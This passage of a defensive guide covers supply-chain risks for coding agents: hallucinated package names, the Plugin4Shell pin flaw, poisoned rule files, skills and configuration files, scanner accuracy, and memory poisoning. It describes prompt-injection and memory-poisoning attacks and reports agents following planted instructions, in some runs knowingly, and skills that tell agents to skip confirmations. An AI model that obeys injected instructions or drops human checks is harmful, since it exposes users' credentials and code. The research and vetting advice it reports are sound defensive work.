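Agents can also pass an invented package name on to other agents. In October 2025 someone added 47 AI-generated skills to a public repository, apparently without reviewing them. At least two included instructions to run react-codeshift, a package that did not exist. Its name combines jscodeshift and react-codemod, which are both real tools.

Charlie Eriksen of the security company Aikido found the name while searching GitHub for commands that referred to missing packages. Eriksen registered it with an empty package on 14 January 2026. By then it had reached 237 repositories, according to Eriksen's *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*. Most were direct copies of the original repository. One user had copied the skill into more than 30 projects, and someone had translated it into Japanese.

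New packages usually get a burst of downloads from automated scanners on the first day and none afterwards. This one kept getting one to four a day. Eriksen concludes that agents were following the skill's instructions. That is plausible, although a download by an agent looks the same in the counts as one by a person who copied the command. None of the affected repositories was major, and nobody was harmed because Eriksen had registered the package.

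Vaughan (2026) points out in *Slopsquatting* that an agent with loose permissions can name a package and install it in the next command, with no person in between. A human developer might have noticed that the package did not exist when the first installation failed.

### Whether searching first solves the problem

Churilov did not test agents that can search a registry before they answer, and notes that retrieval could eliminate invented names. The closest measurements from 2026 concern code repositories, where a user asks for a project by its short name and the agent has to work out which GitHub account owns it.

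In *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) gave this task to six models without search. The models named the wrong owner in 92.4% of answers about ten projects from 2025, but in only 0.9% of answers about five famous older ones, probably because the newer projects were missing from their training data.

The researchers then tested three models in Cursor CLI, a coding agent with web search. The agent found the right repository in 93.4% of the 939 runs where it searched first, and was wrong in 99.1% of the 442 runs where it did not. Whether it searched depended on the model and on small differences in wording. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never searched when told to clone one project but usually did when asked to print the command for cloning it, while Gemini 3 Flash did the reverse.

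Attackers can predict many of the wrong guesses, register them in advance and put hostile instructions there. Spira and colleagues call this HalluSquatting. They tested it on six coding assistants, using a repository they had registered themselves, and the planted instructions worked in 20% to 65% of trials. For assistants that install skills by name, the rate was 40% to 100%. The researchers told the affected companies before publishing.

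Most of these models now have successors, and package names may behave differently from repository names. Still, runs with and without search differed so much that a team should not let the model decide whether to search. The harness can look up every new name before any installation. Even a search won't always identify the right project. One project shared its name with others, and agents often chose the wrong one even when they searched.

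### Pins, lockfiles, hashes and copies

Once a team has chosen a package, it needs to keep getting the same one. The simplest way is to pin the version, which prevents an automatic upgrade to a later, malicious release. But pinning relies on the registry to return the same file for that version number, and it covers only the packages the team lists. Those packages may require others, whose versions can still change.

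A lockfile closes the second gap by recording the exact version of every package the resolver selected, including indirect dependencies. It works only if the install command follows it. In npm, for example, the ordinary install command may update the lockfile. Build machines should use the stricter command, which stops if the lockfile and the dependency list don't match.

Most lockfiles can also hold a hash for each file. The hash protects against a registry that returns altered contents, and against a dependency-confusion attack in which an outsider has copied both the name and the version number. A file that was already malicious when someone chose it will still match its hash.

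A vendored copy is a package's source code stored inside the project. The project can then be built even if the registry is down or has deleted the package. However, upgrades take more work, and some vulnerability scanners may not recognise the copy. A code-generating agent may also be allowed to edit the copy as it would any other project file, so the team still needs to compare it with the original hash.

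### Plugin4Shell

Coding agents have their own dependencies, including plugins. A plugin can bundle skills, commands and programs, and it usually runs with all of its user's permissions. Red Hat (2026) warns that reinstalling an unpinned plugin fetches whatever is on the repository's default branch at that moment. Marketplaces therefore let publishers pin a plugin to a commit hash, a 40-character identifier for an exact snapshot of its code.

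On 17 September 2026 the security company AIR reported that these pins did not work reliably in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot or Gemini CLI. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* explains that the agents requested the pinned snapshot but never checked that they had received it. Even if the marketplace had reviewed the plugin properly, someone who controlled its repository could make the request return different code, and the agent would still report a clean installation at the pinned commit.

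The agents used the hash to request code but didn't check what they received, so they had to trust the repository's owner to send the right code. A hash protects the user only if the program compares it with the hash of what arrived. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes the fix as one line that makes this comparison and stops if the two differ.

AIR had told all four companies about the flaw in June. Anthropic fixed Claude Code that month in version 2.1.179, and OpenAI fixed Codex in version 0.146.0, which AIR verified in August. Google said it would not fix Gemini CLI because it was retiring the product. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) found no fix for Copilot as of 27 September, although GitHub's documentation described pinned plugins as immune to this kind of change. It also found that the release notes for Claude Code 2.1.179 did not mention the flaw, so a team that uses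 release notes to decide when to upgrade could have missed the fix.

AIR's more dramatic claims deserve some caution because it sells a plugin marketplace and filter that it says the flaw did not affect. There is good evidence for the flaw itself, since OpenAI's public changelog includes a new check on pinned plugins and Anthropic confirmed to AIR that it had made its own fix.

An attacker would need control of the plugin's repository, but a pin is meant to protect users when whoever controls the repository can't be trusted. AIR argues that only a change to the agent can fully restore the pin's guarantee. A team whose agent has no fix can stop using plugins from outside repositories or keep its own reviewed copies.

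The retailer can also check files independently. samy-blog describes a small personal project called Seal, which records the hash of every file in a plugin after review and checks the hashes again before the agent loads the plugin. The retailer can test whether its package installation checks hashes too. On an isolated machine, someone changes one character of a hash in a copy of the lockfile and runs the normal install command. If the installation succeeds, nothing is checking the hashes.

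### Approving a new dependency

Hashes protect against changes to a package only after someone has chosen it, so the company also needs a procedure for choosing packages. An ordinary program can do most of the checks below, and only packages new to the company need all of them.

1. **Existence.** The program looks up the exact name in the registry that the source rules assign to it. If the name is missing, the request ends there, and nobody should "fix" it by installing the nearest match.
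2. **Age.** The program reports when the package first appeared and how many releases it has had. A package that is a few weeks old deserves suspicion, particularly if a model suggested it. A patient attacker can let a package age, so a long history is only weak evidence of safety.
3. **Source repository.** The publisher writes the link on the registry page and can point it at anyone's project. The reviewer should therefore start from the project's own documentation and confirm that it gives the same package name. Publisher identity and signed attestations can add stronger evidence.
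4. **Need.** The reviewer asks whether the standard library or an approved package already does the job. This is often the cheapest protection, since a package that nobody installs needs no further checks or upgrades.
5. **Approval.** Someone other than the request's author accepts the package for a stated purpose. The agent's recommendation should count for little, partly because a hostile rule file or skill can steer its choice of packages.
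6. **Hash.** A separate job downloads the approved version, records its hash and those of its indirect dependencies, and stores the files in the private registry.
7. **Installation with scripts disabled.** Npm can run a package's own scripts automatically during installation, and DEV Community describes such scripts as the typical way for malicious packages to steal keys. Python packages that arrive as source code can also run code while pip builds them, so the company should prefer prebuilt files.

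Disabling scripts only delays some attacks, because hostile code can also run when the agent tests the program or when the finished product starts. The delay still lets the team scan the files before any of their code runs. A few genuine packages need their scripts to work, and the company can allow those by name.

The private registry has to enforce the result, because if it fetches any public package the builder requests, the builder can skip the procedure with one command.

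### How long to wait for a new release

A company can refuse new releases until they reach a certain age, such as seven days. This gives security firms and other users time to find malicious code. Automated scanners examine new packages whether or not anyone uses them, so the benefit does not depend entirely on other companies installing the release first.

Many malicious releases are removed quickly. In September 2025, attackers published hostile versions of chalk and debug, two very popular npm packages, and the maintainers and npm removed them within hours. Waiting even one day before installing new releases would have avoided them. The backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool for Linux, was in published versions for about five weeks in early 2024 before an engineer noticed it, so a seven-day wait would not have helped.

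The same wait is dangerous when the new release fixes a flaw that attackers are already using. Pixee, a security company, gives an example from 2026. Attackers began exploiting a flaw in Magento, an online-shop platform, on 4 September, and Adobe released a fix on 7 September. A shop that upgraded immediately was exposed for three days, while one with a seven-day wait would have been exposed for ten.

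The second example is Elementor Pro, a website add-on. Its developer fixed a serious flaw on 19 August, but about two thirds of installations still had a vulnerable version on 4 September. One security firm blocked more than 190,000 attempts to exploit it. A careful company that waited two weeks or more to install new versions would be nearly as exposed as the sites that were slow to upgrade.

Both products face the public internet, where attackers can reach them directly. A flaw in a library deep inside an internal program may be much harder to exploit. How long to wait before updating therefore depends on what the program does, and urgent fixes should be exempt from the wait.

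Attackers could exploit that exception by describing a malicious release as a security fix. The company should grant it only when a vulnerability database or another source outside the package confirms the flaw. Someone should also read the differences between the two versions, which are often small for an urgent fix. For ordinary upgrades, a seven-day wait seems a reasonable default. It would have stopped the short-lived attacks, and ordinary upgrades are rarely needed sooner.

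Agents can create the opposite problem by choosing old versions. As Tech Jacks Solutions points out, a model's training data doesn't cover flaws discovered after training, so the model may confidently recommend a vulnerable version. A check against current vulnerability records catches this, provided it runs outside the model.

### The refund agent's dependency list

Suppose the builder drafts the following list for the refund agent.

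| Draft entry | What the checks find | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Database driver, a two-year-old version | Genuine package, but this version has a known vulnerability | Pin the fixed version |
| Internal queue client, any version | Private package; the draft container file adds the public registry as an extra index | Pin the current version and remove the extra index |
| Client library for the language model, newest version | Genuine package; the newest release is two days old and fixes no known flaw | Pin the previous release |
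| Helper for formatting refund notices | Exists on the public registry, but is three weeks old and has no source repository | Reject it |
| Test framework | Genuine package, needed only during the build | Pin it, but leave it out of the finished container |

Of the listed packages, the formatting helper is the most likely to have a name that a model invented and someone then registered. The retailer can reject it without proving this, because the language model already words the notices and a few lines of ordinary code can do the rest. Even if there had been a good reason to list the helper, its age and missing repository would have justified refusing it.

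After these changes, four direct dependencies remain, but they may bring in dozens of indirect ones. Nobody will research each of those by hand, but the program can check their age and known vulnerabilities, and the reviewer can look at which names are new to the company. The separate job then writes the lockfile. The builder can read the lockfile but cannot change it, and the build fails if the code needs a package that isn't listed there.

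This list was correct on the day of approval, but the refund agent may run for years. Somebody will eventually find a flaw in one of its packages, and the pins will keep the vulnerable version in service until someone changes them. The retailer needs to compare the lockfile of every deployed agent with current vulnerability records, ideally every day, and make a named employee responsible for acting on the results. Otherwise a warning about the refund agent may reach only the developer who requested the agent, and that developer may have left the company.

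## Vetting templates, rule files and skills before the agent uses them

The refund agent's dependency list covers the packages its code needs, but the builder also relies on files that tell it how to build: the retailer's template for new agents, the project's rule files and any skills developers have installed. *Authoring Agent Skills* (2026) recommends treating a skill as a software dependency, and templates and rule files deserve the same treatment. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) worked with the toll-road company Transurban and report in *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* that skill files rarely go through dependency scanning, code review or origin checks before an agent acts on them.

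### Why a copied instruction file is riskier than a document

An agent should take only facts from an ordinary document, but it should follow the instructions in a rule file and treat skills similarly. According to Li and colleagues, the harness puts the name and description of every installed skill into the system prompt before the user asks for anything, and the model loads the full instructions when a request seems relevant. A hostile sentence in the description can therefore affect sessions that never use the skill. A reviewer who skims the description to get to the instructions may miss the more dangerous part.

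Yang and colleagues report that developers get skills and agent settings by downloading them from public marketplaces, cloning open-source projects that contain them, or copying them between the company's own repositories. Even a copy from an internal repository may have originally come from a stranger, and it may no longer show where it came from. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* that anyone can publish a skill with only a text file and a week-old GitHub account.

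A bad template also affects every agent the company builds from it. The studies described below tested rule files and skills, not templates. But a template often contains its own rule files and settings, so the results should apply to those parts.

### Files that persuade and files that run commands

A poisoned rule file works only if the model follows its instructions, but a poisoned configuration file can run a command without involving the model. Code editors, coding agents and package managers all have settings that run a command automatically at certain moments, such as when someone opens a folder, starts an agent session or installs packages. The program runs the command itself, without the agent proposing it, so neither the model's resistance to prompt injection nor a classifier that checks the agent's proposed actions will stop it.

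The Miasma worm used such settings in June 2026. SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* describes a change to one open-source project that looked like a routine dependency update. The change added several small configuration files that all started the same hidden program, which searched for cloud, package-registry and GitHub credentials. Across the campaign, the attackers used settings for seven tools, including Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor and npm. Most tools that run commands when a folder opens first ask the user whether to trust the folder, but SafeDep says developers click through the prompt without reading it.

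A well-known owner is weak evidence that a template is safe. Constantin (2026) reports in *Self-replicating Miasma worm hits 73 Microsoft GitHub repositories in supply chain attack* that GitHub disabled 73 of Microsoft's repositories after attackers used previously stolen credentials to plant files aimed at coding agents. SafeDep counted 121 affected repositories.

The trust prompt may also come too late. *The repo someone sent you can run code before you read it* (Heaton, 2026) describes eight flaws that Manifold Security found in seven command-line coding agents. In each case, a setting in the project's Git configuration made the agent run a command outside its sandbox. In Claude Code and one other agent, this happened before the user had accepted the trust prompt. An ordinary clone creates a fresh Git configuration, but a zip archive or shared folder can carry the attacker's. The retailer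 should therefore not distribute templates in either form.

A skill can contain both instructions and scripts, and the model sees a script's output but not its source. In a December 2025 demonstration that Li and colleagues recount, a skill for making GIFs returned normal results while its script downloaded and ran ransomware. Reading only the skill's instructions would not have revealed the ransomware.

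The retailer therefore needs a person to check the text for inappropriate instructions and a program to list every file that can start a command in the company's tools. Most templates need few such files, so the team can delete the rest. Until both checks are complete, developers should open the project only in a disposable workspace without secrets.

### How often agents obey poisoned files

*Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes AIShellJack, an early large test of two coding assistants, Cursor and GitHub Copilot. The researchers put 314 test payloads into rule files from a popular public collection, then asked the assistants to refactor real projects according to those rules. The payloads were instructions to take actions such as listing credentials or creating user accounts. The researchers let both assistants run commands without confirmation and tried each payload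 once per set-up.

Attack success rates ranged from 41% for Copilot with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 84% for Cursor on its most vulnerable project. In Cursor's automatic mode, success rates by attack category ranged from 56% for sending data out to 93% for gaining initial access, which had only three payloads. The researchers counted an attack as successful even if the assistant ran only part of the command. When they checked a sample of successes by hand, 90% had run in full, so counting only full runs would lower the rates by about a tenth.

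AIShellJack tested models from mid-2025, which several generations have since replaced. A 2026 follow-up by the same researchers adds a finding that remains more relevant. Removing the assistant's terminal access does not fully solve the problem, because a poisoned file can instead make the assistant write malicious calls into source code that the developer later runs.

In a newer test, Yang and colleagues turned 471 shell commands into 2,826 malicious skills that looked harmless and gave them to two agents available at Transurban. Gemini CLI tried to run the command in about 96% of runs and Qwen Code in 72% to 74%. The Qwen Code figure is less certain because the verdicts of the three models that judged its runs matched no more often than chance. The agents explicitly refused on safety grounds in only 2% of all runs. Most of the other unsuccessful attacks failed because the agent overlooked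 the planted step or mentioned it without running it, which is a weak defence.

A rule file's location can matter as well as its content. According to rulestack, in *A web page can drop AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md into ~/Downloads*, Forever Security found that Codex obeyed a rule file planted in the downloads folder in more than 90% of tries, and Claude Code in about half. This is a second-hand report on a blogging site, but developers should still take the simple precaution of starting the agent only inside a project folder whose rule files their company has approved.

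### A rule file that replaces a package

A poisoned rule file can also corrupt the dependency list. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files*, tested whether such files could make an agent use an attacker's package in place of a well-known one. The substitutes were harmless copies that printed a message, and the researchers kept them on a private registry.

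They used five popular Python packages, including pandas and NumPy, and ran the OpenHands agent with five open-weight models and confirmation switched off. They counted only tasks in which the agent chose the correct package when the rule file was clean. With the poisoned file, the agent imported the attacker's chosen package in 79% of these tasks on average. Among tasks whose code had run correctly with the clean file, the finished program ran and used that package in 68%.

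Some commercial agents did no better. These figures give the share of tasks in which each agent imported the attacker's package, from the most resistant of the five packages to the least:

| Agent and model | Attacker's package imported |
|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 31% to 59% |
| Cursor, automatic choice of model | 69% to 98% |
| Cursor with Composer 2.5 | 81% to 96% |
| OpenHands with GPT-5.5 | 39% to 98% |

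Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models that may resist better, but there is some reason to doubt it. When Wang and colleagues kept the agent the same and changed the model, the more capable models were more likely to import the wrong package. They think this is because stronger models follow instructions more faithfully. In Gray Swan's competition, where the hostile text sat in places such as code comments, capability made little difference. Training that teaches models to distrust outside text but obey rule files could explain the difference between these results.

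Claude Code's behaviour in the NumPy tasks supports this explanation. It used the attacker's package in 27 of 87 runs, and in 22 of those it cited the poisoned rule as its reason. In three more, it recognised the text as an attack and complied anyway. It refused out of suspicion in only 16 runs. In another 33, it first imported the wrong package, found that it was not installed, and went back to NumPy without trying to install it.

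Those 33 runs suggest that if a private registry blocks the attacker's package, an agent may return to the right one, and at worst the build fails. But the registry would not stop a rule file that specifies either a broader permission policy or an approved package with the wrong settings.

The attack was also weaker in larger projects. The import rate fell to 18.6% on 43 tasks that changed several files in an existing project. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the amount of other text reducing the poisoned rule's influence. The retailer's builder usually starts a small project from a template, so its work is probably closer to the tests with the higher rates.

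### What surveys of published skills have found

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills in the Wild*, collected 42,447 skills from two marketplaces in December 2025. They removed duplicates, very short skills, non-English skills and skills whose repositories had disappeared, which left 31,132. Their scanner, which combined fixed rules with language-model classifiers, flagged 26.1% of these for at least one vulnerability. The most common kinds were data exfiltration (13.3%) and privilege escalation (11.8%). Li and colleagues' later summary lists prompt injection as the most common, which does not match the original figures.

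On 200 hand-labelled skills, 86.7% of the scanner's flags were correct, and it found 82.5% of the vulnerable skills. If those rates held for the whole collection, the false flags and missed skills would roughly cancel out, and about 27% of the skills would actually be vulnerable.

But "vulnerability" here includes an unpinned dependency or an unnecessarily broad permission as well as deliberate theft. The researchers say their scanner cannot reliably distinguish malice from negligence. It flagged two thirds of the skills for security testing, often because they were designed to test for weaknesses. Only 5.2% of all skills had a pattern that the researchers thought strongly suggested malice.

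Confirmed malicious skills are much rarer. Yang and colleagues cite a study that checked the behaviour of 98,380 skills and confirmed 157 as malicious, or about one in 630. If that rate applied to the other collection, and every malicious skill was flagged, only about one flagged skill in 160 would be malicious. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different collections and methods. The rate can also rise sharply in a particular marketplace. Li and colleagues report that in February 2026, investigators attributed at least 1,184 malicious skills on ClawHub to twelve accounts.

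A skill can be harmless today and still be a risk. *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?* (2026) reports that in tests of 633 real skills in several agents, 25.1% of 2,963 runs used a path that outside content could exploit. The researchers do not call those skills malicious, but they turned 15 of them into complete attacks with small changes.

Links to outside instructions are a particular concern. The security company AIR scanned 142,836 published skills and found that 17,822, about one in eight, relied on external instructions that were not guaranteed to stay the same. Li and colleagues, who report the survey, put installations at 6.7 million. Many of these links probably lead to ordinary documentation. The survey counts skills that someone else could redirect and doesn't measure how many have been redirected.

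AIR had demonstrated the danger in June 2026. Its researchers published a skill with no harmful content of its own, got a community project to accept it, and advertised it. The skill sent agents to a web page the researchers controlled, which they changed after the skill had passed review. AIR says it reached more than 26,000 agents. The Hacker News (2026) notes that this figure comes from AIR alone. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) traces the pull request, its review and the file on GitHub.

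### How a company can vet these files

Suppose a developer at the retailer finds a public skill for writing message-queue clients and wants the builder to use it for the refund agent. Snyk's *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills* reports that the marketplace skills.sh lists more than a million skills and argues that manual review cannot keep up. That is a problem for marketplaces, but a company has to review only the files it uses, which may be a few dozen.

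The retailer first needs an internal catalogue of approved templates, rule files and skills, and a setting outside the agent's control that stops the builder from loading any others. The Hacker News recommends starting with an inventory, because people installed many skills without review. The catalogue should also cover files that developers copy between the company's own projects.

Each entry needs a named owner who can explain what the file is for, decides on updates and is responsible when something goes wrong. For the queue skill, this might be the developer who asked for it, but someone else should approve it. When the owner changes jobs, the company should find a new owner or remove the entry. Old templates are especially likely to remain after everyone who understood them has left.

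The reviewer then reads everything in the skill, including its description, instructions, scripts and any outside pages it refers to, and compares each part with the stated purpose. A skill for queue clients has no obvious reason to read saved credentials, change a rule file or contact an unrelated host. The reviewer should read the raw text, which shows any hidden comments. If the skill depends on an outside page, the team can store a reviewed copy in the catalogue and link to that copy instead.

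Reviewers should look especially carefully for instructions that weaken human oversight. *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (2026) estimates that 5.8% of English-language skills contain at least one, such as an instruction to skip a confirmation or not to stop. About 70% of these instructions had no limits on where they applied. "Run the unit tests without asking" may be reasonable in an isolated workspace, but a general instruction not to ask is not. Another 16.9% of skills had instructions that tightened oversight, so reviewers should not treat every mention of approval as suspicious.

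Long files are harder to review, and a few hundred lines of generic coding advice may add little. The reviewer can delete whatever the company does not need and save the shorter file as the company's own version. The company then loses automatic updates, but the next reviewer has less text to check.

The catalogue should hold one fixed version of each file with a hash, and someone should test that the agent checks the hash, since the Plugin4Shell flaw defeated version pins in several agents. A hash of a skill's files does not cover a web page that the skill refers to, so in AIR's demonstration the hash would have stayed the same throughout.

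Reading a skill also cannot reveal everything it will do. *TRUSS* (2026) distinguishes risks that a scanner can detect before installation from behaviour that appears only when the agent runs the skill. The retailer should therefore run the builder in its isolated test environment on several ordinary tasks, with and without the queue skill, and compare the resulting files, commands and network requests. Something outside the agent must keep the log, because in one demonstration that Li and colleagues describe, a skill copied a whole codebase to an outside server and left the agent's audit log empty.

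The trial should use the same harness as the real work. A skill can declare that it needs only certain tools. Claude Code applies that restriction, but Anthropic's Agent SDK ignores it, according to Li and colleagues. After the trial, the team should check whether the skill has changed any rule files, settings or stored memories, because removing the skill may not undo those changes. Even a good result shows only how the skill behaved in the trial tasks.

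Updates need a new review, but the reviewer can concentrate on what changed. *How Agent Skills Evolve* (2026) notes that earlier surveys mostly treated skills as static, so a clean result in a survey is little evidence that the next version is safe. Li and colleagues suggest asking for approval again only when a change exceeds some threshold, to avoid constant prompts. A threshold based on length would miss a one-sentence attack, but if the catalogue is small, someone can read every change.

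*A daily scan for poisoned agent-config files* (2026), from a small company called Workloft, describes a program that automates part of this vetting. The program records a hash of each instruction and settings file, then examines only new or changed ones. It covered 116 files in 43 repositories, caught all ten planted malicious files, and wrongly flagged three real files. Workloft wrote both the program and the planted files, so an attack written by someone else would be a harder test.

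Public marketplaces handle withdrawal worse than any other step. Li and colleagues describe a malicious skill that accumulated more than 1.7 million installations in July 2026. The hosting platforms removed it within twelve hours of notification, but the removal did not affect existing copies. The retailer should be able to remove a catalogue entry, block its hash and delete installed copies from one place. If a skill was hostile, the retailer must also replace any credentials it could have read. If a template was bad, the retailer must then find and repair every agent built from it, which requires records of what went into each agent.

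The procedure might take a few hours for a skill with several scripts and much less for a short rule file. Nobody appears to have measured how many malicious files it would stop. Its main benefit may be making developers ask whether they need the file. The retailer could probably replace the public skill for the queue client with a page of instructions written by its own staff.

### Whether scanners can replace the reviewer

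Rule files are difficult for injection detectors because they consist of instructions even when they are harmless. Wang and colleagues gave five detectors 100 rule files from public repositories and 100 poisoned copies:

| Detector | Poisoned files missed | Harmless files flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-DeBERTa | 100 of 100 | 3 of 100 |
| PromptGuard | 46 of 100 | 5 of 100 |
| DataSentinel | 49 of 100 | 16 of 100 |
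| PromptArmor | 20 of 100 | 34 of 100 |
| PIShield | 21 of 100 | 11 of 100 |

PIShield's false-alarm rate may be acceptable for a company with a small catalogue, although Wang and colleagues consider even that rate too high for practical use. If the retailer had 116 such files, PIShield would wrongly flag about 13 of them. Someone could check those in a day, and later scans would cover only the changes. The missed files matter more, because one in five poisoned files would pass, so a clean result cannot justify skipping the review.

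Scanners for skills, such as NVIDIA's open-source *SkillSpector*, examine scripts as well as text. Workloft's *Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours* (2026) reports running SkillSpector on 107 skills, plugins and sets of configuration files. It produced 276 high or critical findings, none of them malicious. Seven were accurate observations about broad settings or unsafe habits, and the other 269 were false alarms, some caused by text that warned agents about prompt injection. SkillSpector also blocked nine of the ten malicious skills that Workloft had planted. It took about 3.5 seconds per skill, which is fast enough for a first filter, but somebody has to read the findings.

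Determined attackers can evade scanners better than Workloft's ten samples did. The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* reports that the security company Trail of Bits got past ClawHub's detector, Cisco's scanner and the three scanners built into the major skill registries. An attacker can run the same scanner in private and keep changing the skill until it passes. AIR did not need to do this, because the harmful text was not in the skill when the scanners examined it.

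### Protective instructions

A team can also add instructions on what the agent should refuse. *SKILLSHIELD* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) bases its security instructions on known attacks and puts them in the system prompt at the start of each session. They are always present because ordinary skills load when the model considers them relevant, and a hostile request could persuade the model to skip a protective one.

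The researchers tested it with six models on RedCode, a benchmark of harmful coding requests. One general set of instructions reduced the share of harmful actions that the agents carried out from 67.4% to 43.6%, and the average severity of the malware they wrote from 3.37 to 0.58 on a ten-point scale. Instructions that covered only the type of attack in the test reduced the share of harmful actions to 14.5%, but a team rarely knows in advance which type it will face. The protection against harmful actions weakened when the request asked the model to play a role.

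Across 731 ordinary software tasks, agents with SkillShield refused only 0.14% on safety grounds. Wu and colleagues did not measure whether the agents completed the rest.

These results provide little evidence about poisoned templates, rule files or skills. RedCode does not separate harmful requests by source, and Wu and colleagues make no claim about instructions hidden in project files. They also did not test attackers who revise their requests to get around the deployed instructions. Even on RedCode, more than four in ten harmful actions went ahead with the general version of the instructions. The retailer could reasonably add such instructions for the builder, since they need no extra software, but their presence is no reason to approve a skill. If the retailer downloads the instructions ready-made, they need the same review as any other skill.

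## Controlling what the agent stores in memory and reads back

The retailer can approve templates, rule files and skills before the builder uses them. Memory is harder to approve in advance because it changes as the builder works, and the builder writes much of it. A team may vet its catalogue carefully without ever having read an entry in its agent's memory.

### What a coding agent remembers

The simplest kind of memory is a set of project notes, such as which command runs the tests. An agent may also keep summaries of past sessions, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. It may also save examples of earlier work, such as a bug and its repair. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) notes that the quality of these examples matters more than their number, since uncurated ones can carry errors into later repairs.

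When there are too many entries to load at once, the agent needs a searchable store. An embedding model typically turns each entry into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the store returns the entries closest to the current request. An attacker can therefore make an entry more likely to be retrieved by wording it like the requests they expect.

### From a note to new code

*Building an agentic memory system for GitHub Copilot* (GitHub, 2026) gives an example. While reviewing a pull request, Copilot detects that a developer has changed the same version number in three files. It stores the fact that the three must match, the reason, and a citation to the relevant line in each file. At the start of a later session, the harness adds the project's most recent memories to the prompt, with an instruction to check each memory's cited lines before relying on it. If the agent then changes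 the version number in one file, it can use the memory to update the other two.

A bad entry can be saved and reused in the same way. Suppose the retailer's builder reads a web page that falsely claims every client of the message queue needs access to all queues, and saves the claim as a project fact. A month later, it builds the delivery-status agent, retrieves the note and writes a policy that grants access to every queue. The builder never opens the web page in this second session, and the page may no longer exist.

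Unlike a template, this note has no approved version for a reviewer to compare it with. It is in the builder's own words and looks like its own conclusion. *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) cites Louck's argument that an agent can hide the untrusted origin of information in this way simply by summarising it.

In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) planted text in a minor notes file telling the agent to install a vulnerable package. GPT-5.2 did not install the package, but it moved the instruction into AGENTS.md, which the agent loads in every session. The history of AGENTS.md would have shown that the agent added the instruction.

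### The first experiments

*AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) tested an attack on three agents, which handled driving, question answering and health records. It assumed that the attacker could add a few entries to the store and had full access to the embedding model. The attacker computed a trigger phrase that made the agent retrieve the hostile entries whenever a request contained it. With less than 0.1% of the store poisoned, the agents retrieved hostile entries 82% of the time, and the whole attack succeeded 63% of the time. Performance on requests without the trigger fell by less than 1%.

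These assumptions are hard to meet with a team's memory, because the attacker must be able to write directly to the store and someone's request must contain the trigger.

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025) describes MINJA, an attack that needs no direct access to the agent's memory. When an agent's users share one memory, an attacker who is an ordinary user can make requests that lead the agent to save misleading records. The agent later relies on those records when it works for someone else. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) gives the attack's success rate as 76.8%.

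This assumption is realistic for any team whose agent learns from everyone who talks to it. It applies less to Copilot's memory, because GitHub lets only users with write access to a project create shared facts about it. That restriction excludes strangers, but it doesn't stop a dishonest contractor who has write access.

### Hostile documents and planted entries

An outsider is more likely to reach a team's memory through a document. Huang, Zhang and Jia (2026), in *When Malicious Instructions Persist*, assumed an attacker who only publishes a document and waits for a user to give it to an agent. They tested Claude Code and OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent, with models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. Claude Code stored the document's hostile rule in 66.9% of trials and OpenClaw in 73.7%. The agents still answered between 81% and 93% of ordinary questions correctly, depending on the model.

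In later sessions, the rule made the agent leak private information in 81.7% of trials on Claude Code and 55.5% on OpenClaw. These rates seem to cover only sessions that began with the rule in memory, since Claude Code's leak rate is higher than its storage rate. If so, multiplying each agent's storage rate by its leak rate gives a rough overall success rate of 55% for Claude Code and 41% for OpenClaw.

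Gadgil and colleagues had much less success with Anthropic's and OpenAI's own models. In early trials, they found it difficult to get Claude Code or Codex to change its memory files by showing it outside text. The choice of model may explain much of the difference, but they report no success rate for these trials and did not pursue this method further.

They instead planted instructions directly in the files of a small test workspace, as might happen when a user copies a stranger's configuration. Each figure below is the share of ten trials in which the agent followed the planted instructions.

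| Planted instruction | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add code that exposes a private key | 80% | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| Install a package version with known flaws | 100% | 90% | 0% | 80% |
| Recommend a particular credit card | 10% | 0% | 40% | 100% |

The two stronger models refused to carry out the obvious theft but usually installed the package, which looked like routine setup. To a builder of agents, an instruction to grant a slightly broad permission probably also looks more like routine setup than like obvious theft.

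Models also did not always remove the instructions they refused. When Gadgil and colleagues ran several sessions in a row, Opus 4.7 never added the code that exposed the key, but it left the instruction in place every time. A weaker model could then obey it, for instance if the user switches to a cheaper model or a safeguard diverts the request to an older one.

Haiku 4.5 added the code in six of ten first sessions and in all ten second sessions. Gadgil and colleagues think it was less likely to treat the code as suspicious after seeing the same code in an existing file. Once the code is in a file, deleting the memory entry is not enough.

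Cisco reached Claude Code's memory through a malicious software package. When the agent installed the package, a script overwrote the memory files of all the user's projects and changed settings to keep memory on. The agent then recommended storing an API key in the project's source code, without any warning.

Anthropic responded in version 2.1.50 by removing user memories from the system prompt, which gives them less authority over the model. It also told Cisco that it trusts the user of a machine and, by extension, any script running as that user. Under that policy, a single malicious package installed by the agent can tamper with the memory files on a developer's laptop. A disposable workspace with no write access to the real memory files would have limited the damage to one session.

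### What happens after storage

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) added one hostile passage to one tool result and tracked it through five memory systems that each started empty. GPT-5.6 Luna carried out series of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. The researchers also had another model tailor the passage to each memory system.

| Memory system | Runs that stored the passage | Later tasks that retrieved it | Later tasks that obeyed it | Later tasks that obeyed the tailored version |
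|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99% | 90% | 21% | 44% |
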